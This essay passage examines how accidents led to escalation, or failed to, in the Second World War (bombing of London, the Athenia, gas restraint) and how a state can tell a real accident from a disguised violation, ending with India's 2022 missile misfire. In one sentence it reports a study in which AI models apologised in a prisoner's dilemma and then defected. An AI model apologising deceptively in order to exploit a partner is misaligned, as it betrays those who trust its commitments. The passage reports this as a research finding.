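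The German step is harder to explain as revenge, because Hitler had put up with British raids on the Ruhr for three months. Bombs on Berlin were more embarrassing, since Göring had assured the public that enemy aircraft would never get through, and Hitler was certainly furious. Sallagar cites the historian Telford Taylor, who thought the Berlin raids provoked Hitler into lifting the ban on bombing London and that the attack might otherwise have come later. But Taylor counted revenge as only one of several motives.

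### Churchill's July request

An incident causes a decision if leaders would otherwise have decided differently or at another time. It is a pretext if they had already settled on the step and only needed a justification. An incident can be partly both, because a leader who already wants to act may wait for an excuse, which then affects the timing.

Legro suspects that Churchill was looking for an excuse. On 20 July, five weeks before the accident, Churchill asked the air minister and Newall about bombing Berlin and gave 1 September as a planning date. He invited Sir Charles Portal, the head of Bomber Command, to his country house to discuss the idea that day and again on 17 August. The accident was small, and Churchill had earlier played down German raids by noting how few people each one affected. Colville, who worked in Churchill's office, also thought the incident was tiny. His diary for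 26 August describes the attack on London as the work of "a single aircraft", though it doesn't say that the attack was a mistake.

The July request doesn't prove that Churchill had decided to bomb Berlin regardless. He said he wanted to be able to respond to German attacks on London, which is consistent with preparing a deterrent. He also mentioned waiting for longer nights and the new Stirling bomber, which could explain the date. If he had only wanted an excuse, he could have used the bombs that fell on London proper on 22 August almost as well as those on the 24th, but he sent no bombers to Berlin on the 23rd.

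Two stronger versions of the pretext theory have weak support. David Irving wrote that Britain knew from intercepted signals that Hitler had forbidden attacks on London. He relied on one uncorroborated interview, and a British court found in 2000 that he had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence. The political scientist George Quester proposed that Churchill bombed Berlin to lure the Luftwaffe away from British airfields. Legro finds little direct evidence for this, and Sallagar objects that Fighter Command, the RAF's defensive force, was not yet in serious trouble on 24 August.

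The written evidence of a pretext is better on the German side. On 30 June General Alfred Jodl, a senior officer in the armed forces high command, listed periodic terror attacks on British cities among the ways to defeat Britain. He wanted them "proclaimed as reprisals", although Britain had not yet bombed Berlin. The Luftwaffe had already bombed the German city of Freiburg on 10 May, apparently by mistake, and for years afterwards Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry blamed the British for a massacre of children there. Sallagar thinks Hitler would have invented another pretext if the British had never bombed Berlin.

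### Plans for London before the accident

The historian Richard Overy doubts that the accident made much difference. In a post for OUPblog, he explains the attack of 7 September as the last stage of softening up southern England before a landing planned for the 15th. The Germans hoped to spread panic in the capital and hamper the government's response to an invasion. He writes that they had already ordered these raids when they decided to call the first big one a vengeance attack. The label appealed to people in western Germany, who had spent weeks in shelters and were demanding reprisals.

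Several documents from the time support him. On 13 August, eleven days before the accident, a draft directive at the high command proposed a ruthless air attack on London, if possible on the day before the landing, so that fleeing crowds would block the roads. On 19 August Göring reserved to himself the right to order raids on London and Liverpool, which suggests that he expected to order some. On 3 September he gave his commanders a military reason for the change of target, rather than revenge. He claimed that London must come next because the RAF was down to fewer than a hundred fighters, though his intelligence was badly wrong.

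But the draft was not an order, and Hitler kept his ban on bombing London until 30 August, by which time the RAF had raided Berlin twice. Overy's post mentions an order but gives no date for it. The German naval staff, who were trying to organise the invasion, also saw little connection between it and the Luftwaffe's raids. They complained in their war diary on 12 September that the Luftwaffe was fighting its own war and ignoring the British fleet.

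Sallagar offers another explanation that fits these complaints. He thinks Hitler never meant to land against serious resistance and needed a way to drop the invasion without losing face. A spectacular attack on London would distract the world and might even make Britain give up. Notes by Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, lend this some support. At a conference on 14 September, Raeder advised Hitler to cancel the invasion only when success in the air was at its height, to avoid losing prestige, and Hitler agreed. But the conference took place a week after the attack, so it's weaker evidence of what Hitler was thinking on 30 August.

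Wang goes further than either of them and concludes that the Blitz would have come with or without the Berlin raids. Wang's "for certain" seems too strong for a decision that depended on one erratic man. But the conclusion does seem likely, because Overy and Sallagar agree that Hitler had adequate reasons for the attack without the Berlin raids, even though they disagree about its purpose.

Even a short delay might have mattered to the British. From 24 August the Luftwaffe had concentrated on Fighter Command's airfields and control stations, and Sallagar thinks that a few more weeks of this might have won it control of the air over south-eastern England. Air Vice-Marshal Keith Park, who commanded the fighters defending London, later called his stations "pretty groggy" and said he was thankful that the Germans switched targets. In fighter numbers, Britain's position was less alarming than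 Park remembered. According to Wang, Britain's serviceable fighters rose from 644 at the beginning of July to 746 at the end of August, while Germany's fell from 725 to 438. The shortage of experienced pilots was more serious.

### The claim that the August raid was deliberate

A minority of writers deny that the raid of 24 August was an accident. In a 2023 HistoryNet article, Zita Ballinger Fletcher and Claire Barrett argue from Goebbels's diary that Nazi leaders had planned it well in advance. Goebbels wrote on 7 August of a coming "taste test" for London, and a week later of massive revenge measures to come within days. On 31 August he mentioned no mistake and described the coming night attacks as "new" ones, which Fletcher and Barrett take to mean that the earlier raids were part of the same campaign.

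They also cite the Battle of Britain Historical Society on when and where the bombs fell. Some districts were hit between 11 pm and 1.30 am and others only after 3 am, which looks like a separate raid. The society adds that the pattern of damage suggests some aircraft approached from the west, whereas Rochester and Thameshaven are east of London.

The diary is weak evidence for an order to bomb London that night. It confirms that leading Nazis wanted to attack the city, which Jodl's memorandum and the August draft already show. But Goebbels ran propaganda, not air operations, and his failure a week later to mention a blunder proves little. A planned raid on the 24th is also hard to reconcile with Hitler's decision on 30 August to permit attacks on London, because approving the raid would already have ended the ban.

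The bomb damage is a better argument, but it supports a smaller claim. It suggests that more than one group of aircraft bombed London that night, so the usual account of a single lost formation is probably too simple. Hitler still need not have ordered the bombing, since several crews could have got lost separately or dropped their bombs without much caring where they were.

There is also less evidence for an accident than the story's fame suggests. In many accounts, Göring demanded the names of the crews responsible and threatened to send their commanders to the infantry. Sallagar traced this claim to a single popular book by Cajus Bekker, which cites a staff officer's recollection but no documents. He found no other German source that mentioned the bombing of 24 August. An accident is still the most likely explanation, mainly because it fits Hitler's ban and the small scale of the attack.

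### How far the accident can explain the Blitz

Hitler did not retaliate for the raid on Mönchengladbach, but Churchill did for the one on London. So an apparent accident isn't enough to bring retaliation, even between the same two enemies within a few months. The comparison doesn't show why the responses differed, because too much else had changed. In May Hitler was winning and hoped that Britain would come to terms. In August Churchill was facing an invasion and had few ways to hit Germany except with bombers. Legro attributes the different responses to the two air forces' beliefs about how to fight, but that is one difference among several.

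It is also hard to say exactly what the accident ended. British ministers had loosened their own rule in May, when they allowed Bomber Command to attack targets "as closely related as possible" to purely military ones. Night flying loosened it further, because crews who could not find a factory in the dark could still find a town. German orders for September named docks and power supplies as targets, and in mid-September Hitler was still holding back attacks aimed purely at residential areas. The British Cabinet did not make civilian morale the main aim of its bombing until 1942. Each government could tell itself that it was still observing a limit, but the people being bombed could see where the bombs fell and had no way to see what the crews had been aiming at.

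Sallagar concludes that the accident triggered the attack on London but did not cause it. Nobody recorded the discussions in which Hitler decided to lift his ban, so we can't know what he would have done if the bombers had found Thameshaven. Still, on either Overy's account or Sallagar's, the mistake brought the Blitz forward by about three weeks at most. The last date that month with suitable tides for a landing was 27 September. If Overy is right, the attack on London had to come before then to be of any use, and if Sallagar is right, Hitler needed his distraction by about the same time.

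## Why did restraint on submarines fail after an accident while restraint on gas held?

Britain and Germany entered the Second World War with written limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships and on the use of gas. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank a British passenger liner, apparently by mistake, and by October Germany had largely abandoned the submarine rules. The ban on gas lasted until Germany surrendered, even though both sides had stocks of it and several incidents gave them an excuse to use it. Legro compares the two limits because they involved the same enemies in the same war, so higher stakes can't explain why one failed.

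### The sinking of the *Athenia*

The submarine rules began at the Washington Naval Conference of 1922 and entered international law at the London Naval Conference of 1930. The major powers, including Britain and Germany, reaffirmed them in the London Protocol of 1936. The rules forbade submarines to sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. In practice, a submarine had to surface and stop the ship to search it, which left the submarine open to attack by aircraft and other ships.

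Hitler wanted his navy to keep these rules, at least at first. Unrestricted submarine warfare had helped to bring the United States into the First World War, and he hoped to avoid fighting either Britain or America. German submarines, or U-boats, sailed in August 1939 with orders to observe the rules. Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, repeated the order by radio on 3 September, the day Britain declared war. By then 18 of Germany's 26 ocean-going U-boats were waiting around the British Isles.

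That evening one of them, U-30, sank the passenger liner *Athenia* about 250 miles northwest of Ireland. The liner's crew knew war had begun but believed the Protocol protected them. According to Legro, 1,088 passengers took to the lifeboats and 112 people died.

U-30's young captain, Lemp, said he had taken the *Athenia* for an auxiliary cruiser, a civilian ship converted for naval use, because it was zigzagging and showed no lights. Legro says neither was true. The evening was clear, and U-30 came within 800 yards, close enough for Lemp to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. Nothing suggests he thought the liner had spotted him, so he could have waited. Legro still considers it unlikely that Lemp meant to sink a passenger ship.

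German naval staff soon discussed using this kind of mistake as cover. A staff memorandum of 22 September considered letting U-boats sink darkened ships without warning. Open permission seemed politically too risky, so the memorandum suggested "silent approval" in areas where only British ships operated. A captain who sank a merchant ship would have to write in his war diary that he had mistaken it for a warship, which was also Lemp's explanation. Dönitz's biographer Peter Padfield says this was official policy. Dönitz and another officer testified at Nuremberg that the memorandum was one staff officer's work and that the navy never issued such an order. The memorandum came 19 days after the sinking, so it can't explain why Lemp fired, though it could have influenced the account he gave when he returned at the end of the month.

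Legro blames the crews' training. Dönitz taught them to be aggressive and never to miss an opportunity, and he had revived the First World War doctrine of attacking trade. They had so little practice in telling permitted targets from forbidden ones that the navy had to explain the procedures on the eve of war. On this account, Lemp's training made his mistake likely. When news of the sinking reached Germany, Hitler and Admiral Raeder were sure that no U-boat could have done it, and only Dönitz thought that one of his captains might have.

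The German naval command did not learn that Lemp had sunk the Athenia until he returned, so it could not show contrition before then. Even then, Lemp received only a minimal rebuke, which would hardly have persuaded the British government that the sinking had been against orders.

Britain declared the sinking deliberate and introduced defensive measures, such as arming merchant ships and telling them to report submarines by radio. Legro thinks some of these measures broke the spirit of the Protocol, if not its letter. German submariners then cited these measures when asking their superiors for permission to attack merchant ships freely. By October 1939 Germany was largely doing so against Britain.

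Germany, whose submarine captain had broken the rule, was the first to abandon it, and gave Britain's precautions as its reason. Britain did not start unrestricted submarine attacks on German shipping until the spring of 1940. This differs from the echo effect in tit for tat, where the injured side copies the offence.

Legro says only that the sinking contributed to the collapse, and the rules may not have lasted long without it. On 3 September, Dönitz was already arguing that he needed 300 U-boats to do the job properly. He had 26 and could keep only about a third of them on station at a time, so Germany lost little through restraint in the first weeks, but it would have lost more as the fleet grew. The accident probably ended restraint sooner, much as the bombs on London may have brought on the Blitz sooner.

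### The *Oxley* and the *Bremen*

The first British submarine attack of the war was also a mistake. On 10 September 1939 the *Triton* torpedoed another British submarine, the *Oxley*. Legro points out that each navy had hit the kind of vessel it trained to attack. The Royal Navy thought battleships decided wars at sea and regarded the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers. It used its own submarines mostly to gather intelligence and occasionally to attack warships. British submarines had also done well against other submarines in the First World War. The Germans had designed their listening equipment to find merchant ships, while the British had designed theirs to find submarines.

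A British submarine captain could later have made the same mistake as Lemp. On 12 December 1939 the *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. The *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop for a search, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. According to Legro, the *Bremen* was then being used as a troopship, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it from under water. The captain wrote in his patrol report that he had no special instructions about the *Bremen* and considered himself bound by international law. His superiors had insisted on following the law when the war began.

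Lemp had received much the same orders as the captain of the *Salmon*, so orders alone don't explain why Lemp fired and the other captain surfaced. Lemp met the *Athenia* within hours of the declaration of war, while the captain of the *Salmon* had had three months to get used to being at war. Britain also had less to gain than Germany from sinking merchant ships with submarines, because its surface fleet had already cleared much of Germany's trade from the seas.

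Legro replies to this last point that the Royal Navy had neglected attacks on trade even where they would have been useful. Until the late 1930s it expected its main opponent to be Japan, an island country that depended on shipping. Britain could not afford the battleships for a Pacific war, yet the navy never seriously considered a submarine blockade, which would have been cheaper. This is good evidence that British naval thinking was not only a response to Germany's geographic position.

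### Reports of gas from the battlefield

Governments expected gas warfare and prepared for it. A British review in July 1939 predicted that armies would use chemical troops more than in the First World War. General Hermann Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare, argued that surprise gave the attacker a large advantage because defenders could not stay protected all the time. Britain and Germany nevertheless exchanged pledges at the start of the Second World War not to use gas first.

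The first test came within weeks, during the German invasion of Poland, when Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, which killed and injured several German soldiers. The Germans assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. They were right, though Legro thinks they reached this conclusion more from hope than from careful analysis. Ochsner later described the finding as "a great relief to us". The German Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, but General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped it. He seems to have worried that the propaganda would lead to a gas war.

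In the summer of 1941, Soviet forces captured a German manual on the offensive use of gas, and the Soviet Union claimed that Germany was about to start gas warfare. The German news agency quickly replied that the manual was a training guide, which the Geneva Protocol allowed. It also warned that Germany would respond if the Soviets used the manual as an excuse to start gas warfare themselves.

That same summer German commanders received five reports that Soviet forces had already used gas. One report involved a bomber, two involved artillery and two involved armoured vehicles. Twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The commanders decided they had too little objective evidence of an attack. They conceded that a single gas bomb might have fallen and took the matter no further. Legro doesn't establish who or what had wounded the men, so the case shows how Germany treated an ambiguous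 signal but may not involve an accident.

British officials ignored reports too, including some that pointed to deliberate use. In December 1940 the commander in the Middle East suggested threatening retaliation because Italy seemed to be preparing to use gas in Ethiopia. The War Office refused because it feared that drawing attention to gas without being able to retaliate would show Germany that Britain was afraid of gas. If Italy did use it, British officials were not to publicize the fact.

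In 1942 there was little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The British army preferred to overlook it, since retaliation might bring Japanese gas attacks on India, which was poorly protected. The chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.

In 1942 Stalin feared a German gas attack. To deter one, Churchill promised that the Allies would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. The British chiefs of staff were alarmed, partly because Britain could not check a Soviet claim. Under the pledge, a mistaken report from the Russian front could have started a gas war in western Europe.

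### Leaks from the stockpiles

In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour at Bari in Italy and hit the *John Harvey*, an American supply ship. It was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs of 100 pounds each, which the Allies wanted on hand in case Germany used gas first. The mustard agent got into the harbour water, where there were many sailors, and toxic clouds drifted over the town. Legro writes that some 1,000 civilians died at Bari, as well as soldiers, and that contaminated water and air killed many of them. He doesn't say how many died from gas and how many from the bombing.

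The Allies covered up the accident. Censors restricted news from military bases, and doctors could describe the injuries only in general terms. When the secret began to come out, the Allied military chiefs prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy used it first, but that they were fully ready to retaliate. They would not deny the accident, which they called "a calculated risk".

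Legro contrasts the Allies' silence about the gas at Bari with Britain's reaction to the bombs on London. The comparison is weak because Germany had not used gas at Bari, and publicity would have revealed that the Allies were shipping it to Italy. More seriously, Germany might have taken the cargo as proof that the Allies planned to attack with gas. Silence helped prevent that, regardless of what Allied commanders thought of gas as a weapon.

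At Anzio, south of Rome, a German shell hit an Allied depot containing chemical munitions and released a cloud of gas that drifted to the German side. The Allied commander quickly sent word to his German counterpart that the release was accidental. The German commander believed him, although a lie would have put German troops at a disadvantage.

The story would be an excellent example of communication preserving a limit, but the evidence is thin. Legro dates the incident to 1943, but the Allies landed at Anzio in January 1944. His source is an account that Lord Ritchie-Calder, the wartime director of political warfare at the Foreign Office, gave in a 1968 book. If the story is accurate, the Germans had a reason besides trust to accept the message, because their own gunners had fired the shell.

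As Germany collapsed, its high command tried to avoid giving the Allies any pretext for using gas. In February 1945 it ordered troops to move chemical stocks instead of destroying them, and gave the job top priority when transport was scarce. On 18 April an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the surrounding twenty kilometres. The military leadership recommended halting the transfers and telling the Allies where the sites were. Hitler refused, but the Allies did not respond with gas. They had little reason to use it against an enemy three weeks from surrender.

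Jasło and the Soviet reports of 1941 are therefore the most informative cases. In both, German soldiers had apparently suffered from enemy gas, and their commanders chose not to retaliate. Both incidents were also small and had little military importance, which made them safer to forgive.

### Legro's four explanations

Legro tests four explanations of unintended escalation against the submarine and gas cases and the bombing of 1940. One is Clausewitz's friction, which should make escalation most likely where fighting is most intense and confused.

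Another possible explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals less secure, so they arm or attack. In wartime the danger is greatest when striking first brings a large advantage or when a side might lose its weapons by waiting. Legro finds both conditions largely absent for submarines and bombing. A U-boat captain could usually wait to identify a ship, and no single air raid in 1940 could have done decisive damage. Gas was different because it depended so much on surprise, which favored striking first.

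Standard organisation theory treats armed services as broadly alike. On this view, they all want independence from civilians, prefer to attack and, once a war begins, want to use every weapon they have. The theory therefore predicts that accidents will escalate wherever a service has plans and routines for using the forbidden weapon. Britain and Germany had such routines in all three kinds of warfare.

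Legro attributes the difference to organisational culture. A service that sees a weapon as part of the right way to fight trains to use it, and so has more accidents. It also tends to treat an enemy's accident as hostile, welcome the propaganda and argue for escalation. A service that dislikes the weapon takes more care to avoid accidents. When the enemy has one, it suppresses alarming reports, gives the enemy the benefit of the doubt and resists attempts to exploit the incident.

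The British army disliked gas partly because many officers resented the civilian scientists and specially privileged chemical companies that had come with it in the First World War. Socially conservative regiments also looked down on technical officers, and money was short. The Royal Air Force was more open to gas but didn't want to pay for it at the expense of explosives and incendiaries. German army doctrine relied on fast armoured attacks, which gas would have slowed down because chemical munitions clogged supply lines and contaminated ground hindered movement. Central control over gas would also have clashed with the German habit of leaving decisions to commanders in the field.

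The table gives Legro's predictions for seven outcomes. "Yes" means that an accident or unintended escalation was predicted or did happen. The two bombing outcomes are Britain's raid on Berlin after the bombs on London and Germany's failure to retaliate for British raids in May 1940.

| Outcome | Friction | Security dilemma | Standard organisation theory | Organisational culture | What happened |
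|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain torpedoes the *Oxley*** | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Britain torpedoes the *Bremen*** | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Germany breaks the submarine rules** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Britain escalates bombing** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Germany escalates bombing** | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Britain escalates to gas** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
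| **Germany escalates to gas** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Organisational culture correctly predicts all seven outcomes, standard organisation theory three, and friction and the security dilemma two each. But outperforming these three alternatives is a low standard, because always predicting that nothing would happen would have been right four times.

### Doubts about the scoring

The seven correct predictions are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be, because they come from two countries in one war. The two gas outcomes are especially hard to separate. If Germany had used gas, Britain would very probably have replied with it, so their restraint is better counted as one result than two.

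The rows also cover two kinds of outcome. In the first three, Legro explains whether a submarine hit the wrong target, and in the others he explains how a country reacted to an incident. The *Oxley* belongs only in the first group, because one British submarine sinking another broke no agreement with Germany. The case helps to show that training influences mistakes, but it isn't evidence about which mistakes an enemy will forgive.

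The table leaves out Britain's reaction to the *Athenia*, which fits the theory less well. A navy that looked down on submarine attacks on trade should have been inclined to accept the sinking as an accident, but Britain called it deliberate and responded with measures that strained the rules. Legro could fairly reply that Britain kept its own submarines under restraint for months afterwards, but the prediction would still be only half right, a weaker result than his table suggests.

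Some of the predictions he assigns to the other explanations are also debatable. He says that the security dilemma gave submarine captains no reason to attack without warning, yet he accepts that following the rules made submarines more vulnerable. The *Salmon*, for example, surfaced to follow them and lost its target when an aircraft drove it away. A captain who had heard of such cases might well have felt safer attacking without warning.

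Judging which culture dominates a service also takes discretion. The German navy had a strong battleship tradition alongside its submarine one. The historian Williamson Murray argues that the German air force emphasised strategic bombing, whereas Legro counts the bombing enthusiasts as a minority. With gas, Legro has to decide that the British army's dislike of it mattered more than the air force's greater openness to it. He knew how each case had ended when he made these judgements, and he made the predictions for all four explanations himself. Another scholar using the same files might well have filled in the table differently.

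Legro answers the charge of circularity by arguing that he can identify a culture without looking at the outcome. His evidence includes doctrine, planning papers, exercises, letters and memoirs, much of it from before the war. An observer in the 1930s could have read about Dönitz's training methods and worried about passenger liners. Still, a fairer test would have one group of researchers code the cultures and another code the incidents, and would include countries and wars that Legro didn't study.

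### Fear of retaliation

The simplest rival explanation for restraint on gas is that each side feared retaliation in kind. This fear appears repeatedly in Legro's own evidence. The British army ignored Japan's use of gas in China because it worried about Japanese reprisals against India, and the statement on Bari explicitly threatened retaliation. The same fear makes sense of Halder's worry about propaganda after Jasło, since a government that dreads a gas war has a strong incentive to disbelieve reports that one has begun.

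Retaliation also helps to explain why the submarine rules were weaker. Germany could hurt Britain badly by sinking merchant ships, because Britain depended on imports. Britain could do less additional damage by responding in kind, since its surface ships had already stopped much of Germany's trade. In prisoner's dilemma terms, Britain had already imposed most of the available punishment, so the threat of retaliation that supported the gas ban was much weaker at sea.

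Legro argues in reply that if fear of the enemy had driven decisions, the advantage of surprise should have tempted each side to use gas first. This is a fair objection to an explanation based on the security dilemma, but it is less convincing against one based on deterrence. A surprise attack would have gained little if the enemy could still retaliate with gas, and both countries had prepared extensively to do so.

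His better reply is that military attitudes persisted when the fear should have eased. British chiefs of staff still dismissed the evidence about Japan after the danger to India had passed. When they considered gas in 1944, they objected that it would take up bomber space that could carry high explosives and incendiaries, which they considered proven. This objection reflected a preference about how to fight, not just fear. But Germany could still have retaliated elsewhere in 1944, so the two motives are hard to separate.

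Fear of retaliation doesn't deter the use of every weapon equally well. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though their own were exposed to bombing. So the ability to retaliate seems to have been important to the gas ban, but not enough to guarantee it.

### The taboo on gas

The political scientist Richard Price argues that a moral taboo helped to prevent the use of gas. On his account, people had come to see gas as a separate and illegitimate kind of weapon, so using it needed a special justification that other cruel weapons did not. Legro himself finds it strange that the Allies accepted burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered it illegitimate to kill them with gas.

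A taboo can't be the whole explanation, because all three kinds of warfare carried a stigma between the wars. Governments condemned unrestricted submarine attacks and the bombing of civilians, then did both. A taboo could explain the difference only if it was stronger for gas, and the moral language of the time isn't enough to show that it was. The British objections to gas in 1944 were about bomb loads, and Legro doesn't report anyone objecting that gas was wrong.

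The form of the rules may have mattered as much as the strength of feeling behind them. "No gas" was the kind of clear limit that Schelling thought rivals could find and keep. The London Protocol let submarines attack some ships freely and others only after a search, so a captain had to identify a ship quickly and could break the rule by misjudging it. Gas munitions sat in special stocks, so misidentifying a target was unlikely to lead a commander to fire them.

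The taboo and organisational culture may also have reinforced each other. Armies that expected public disgust had less reason to invest in gas, and without that investment they had less reason to challenge the disgust. However, most of the military objections that Legro lists are practical, such as officers' complaints about mobility, supplies and civilian interference.

Michael Desch's *Culture Clash* (1998), a review of several decades of work on ideas in security studies, criticises cultural explanations more generally. Desch accepts that such theories can usefully supplement realism, the view that states act mainly on considerations of power and security. In a published exchange, Farrell, Price and Desch debated his stronger claim that realism is superior. Testing Legro's cultural explanation against realism requires cases where culture and strategic interest would lead to different behaviour.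 Restraint on gas is a poor test because a realist can attribute it to deterrence.

Hitler's strategy and the German orders both required restraint, but a captain with no urgent need to fire sank the liner *Athenia* anyway. His training helps explain this in a way that Germany's interests can't. Accidental violations are often as small as one captain's mistake, so a realist who objects that such mistakes are too small for a theory of states to explain can't account for how these violations begin.

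Legro tends to weaken his case when he claims too much for culture. He accepts that Britain's caution over Japanese gas in 1942 was a strategic calculation, but says that a culture hostile to gas had defined that calculation. If culture can define any calculation of interest, hardly any evidence could count against his argument. The argument is more useful when he identifies a service's preferences beforehand and examines whether they influenced a decision that leaders could have made either way.

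*Cooperation under Fire* (Legro 2013) extends the argument from accidents to deliberate decisions about the same three kinds of warfare. A reviewer quoted by the publisher found the evidence for military influence persuasive but wanted to know whose preferences count and where they come from. Both questions matter here because leaders and their services often disagreed. Churchill made his promise to Stalin although it alarmed the chiefs, and Hitler overruled his officers about the depots in 1945. The historian Frederic Brown has suggested that Hitler ordered gas attacks near the end of the war and that officers failed to carry them out.

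Legro thinks military preferences have the most influence when civilians lack expertise, operations are complex and there is little time to change plans. All three are common in war, so he recommends that civilian experts review operational plans in advance. For the U-boats, such a review would have meant asking before August 1939 whether crews trained to attack merchant ships could tell a liner from a cruiser.

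## How can a state tell an accident from a disguised violation?

A state that suffers a breach can't see whether the other side's leaders meant it, so it has to judge by what they do afterwards. At Anzio, if the story is true, a German commander took his enemy's word that a gas release was an accident. But in 1939 the German naval staff considered telling U-boat captains to record illegal sinkings as cases of mistaken identity. Since a cheat can also claim that a breach was an accident, the claim should change the victim's mind only to the extent that honest governments are more likely than cheats to make it.

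### How much an early admission should count

Suppose that 20 per cent of breaches of some limit are deliberate. Suppose also that governments promptly disclose 80 per cent of their accidents but only 20 per cent of their deliberate breaches, because a cheat usually hopes that nobody will notice. These are made-up numbers, but they show how the inference works. Out of 100 breaches, the victims would see the following:

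| | Promptly disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidents** | 64 | 16 |
| **Deliberate breaches** | 4 | 16 |
| **Share that is deliberate** | 6% | 50% |

A prompt disclosure lowers the chance that a breach was deliberate from 20 to about 6 per cent, since 4 of the 68 disclosed breaches are deliberate. Silence raises it to 50 per cent. To update on a disclosure using Bayes' theorem, the victim multiplies the initial odds of intent, 1 to 4, by the ratio of the disclosure rates for deliberate and accidental breaches, 20/80, to get 1 to 16.

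A government's silence doesn't prove that a violation was deliberate, because the government may not know what its own forces did. For most of September 1939, the German naval command didn't know what its forces had done.

The result also depends on how suspicious the victim was to begin with. If 60 per cent of a hostile rival's breaches are deliberate, disclosure lowers the chance of intent to 27 per cent and silence raises it to 86 per cent. Cheats who learn that victims forgive early disclosure also have a reason to disclose early. If they disclosed 80 per cent of their deliberate breaches, the victim would learn nothing from disclosure, and the chance of intent would stay at the original 20 per cent.

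Whether to retaliate depends on the harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on the probability that the violation was deliberate. Suppose that retaliating against an innocent rival does three times as much harm as letting a cheat go unpunished. Retaliation then makes sense only if the chance that the violation was deliberate is above 75 per cent, so the victim should hold back even if the other side stays silent. If letting a cheat go unpunished is instead nine times worse than retaliating against an innocent rival, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and the right response depends on whether the other side promptly admits the violation.

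### Excuses that a cheat can't afford

A cheat can make an apology that requires no sacrifice as easily as anyone else can. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* describes an exploiter who apologises and promises to stop in order to be forgiven and exploit the victim again. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) paired copies of commercial AI models in a prisoner's dilemma and found that some also apologised and then defected.

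The evolutionary models of apology showed that compensation has to cost more than the offender gained by cheating. An honest offender can earn the money back through years of further cooperation, which someone who plans to cheat again can't count on. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) puts the minimum at the cost of one act of cooperation, which is what a player in its model saves by defecting.

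Above that level sincere players did best until apologies became too large. Then players who refused to apologise and took revenge after an agreement failed did better. Demanding a larger apology than one would make was also a losing strategy. So a victim who insists on humiliating terms may destroy an agreement that moderate compensation would have saved.

*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) concludes from models of this kind that an apology works only if it is burdensome to make, hard to fake, or both. Some gestures are hard to fake but place little burden on an innocent state. Such a state might lose very little by opening a site to foreign investigators, while a guilty one could have its whole cover story exposed. Admitting a violation early has a similar but smaller effect, because a cheat who does so gives up the chance that nobody will notice and has to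 commit to a story before learning what evidence the other side holds. Once the victim has found out and gone public, the offender gives up almost nothing by confessing.

Punishing the people responsible is also harder to fake than it looks, because officers who are dismissed or court-martialed for following orders have a reason to reveal those orders. This only works if the punishment is severe. A government that had secretly ordered the sinking of the *Athenia* could easily have arranged the mild rebuke that Lemp received.

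The offender can also give up whatever it gained, which removes the motive for cheating. A patrol that strayed over a border can withdraw, and a navy can release a ship it seized by mistake. This doesn't work for photographs or test results, because the offender can't unlearn what they show. Contrition in the game-theory sense goes further, since the offender accepts retaliation without striking back.

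A refusal to do any of these things is only weak evidence that a violation was deliberate. An innocent state may keep investigators out to protect the design of its missiles. It may refuse even a bare apology because it cares about looking strong. In *When "Sorry" Means a Lot*, Bas, Baser and Orsun report a survey experiment in the United States which found that apologising for a minor military incident improved a country's international reputation and raised support at home for restraint, but also made the country look less resolute and less capable.

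Several of these acts together can be very strong evidence of an accident. If honest governments were ten times as likely as cheats to allow an inspection, an inspection would cut the 6 per cent chance of intent in the example to about 0.6 per cent. But that figure is too low if the two signals aren't independent, and they may not be, because a government that planned a disguised violation would probably have planned the apology along with it.

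### The BrahMos missile

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and have fought three wars, so each has good reason not to fire missiles into the other's territory. On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile landed in Pakistan. According to the Pakistani military's account in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022), air defence operators detected the missile inside India at 6.43 pm and saw it suddenly turn towards Pakistan. It came down about 125 kilometres inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area, but hurt nobody.

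India made no public statement until 11 March. The Wire's *India expresses deep regret over accidental firing of missile at Pakistan* (2022) points out that a Pakistani general had already told reporters about the missile. The Indian defence ministry then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and said the government had ordered a court of enquiry.

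India's handling of its accidental missile launch was closer to silence than to prompt disclosure. Pakistan had tracked the missile from inside India and had the wreckage, so a denial would have failed and India lost little by admitting the launch. Pakistan didn't accept the admission as sufficient. It summoned India's chargé d'affaires to protest and, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pakistan demands joint probe into 'accidental' India missile fire* reported, called for a joint investigation. But Kimball (2022) notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that Pakistan did not fire back.

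The circumstances of India's 2022 missile launch into Pakistan probably did more than its statement to make an accident believable. The missile was unarmed and hit no military target, and relations had been improving for some months, according to BusinessLIVE's *India says missile fired into Pakistan was an accident* (2022). India had little obvious to gain from a deliberate launch, except perhaps a test of Pakistan's air defences. If an armed missile had flown the same path and killed people, Pakistan would have found India's two-day delay in acknowledging the launch much harder to tolerate.

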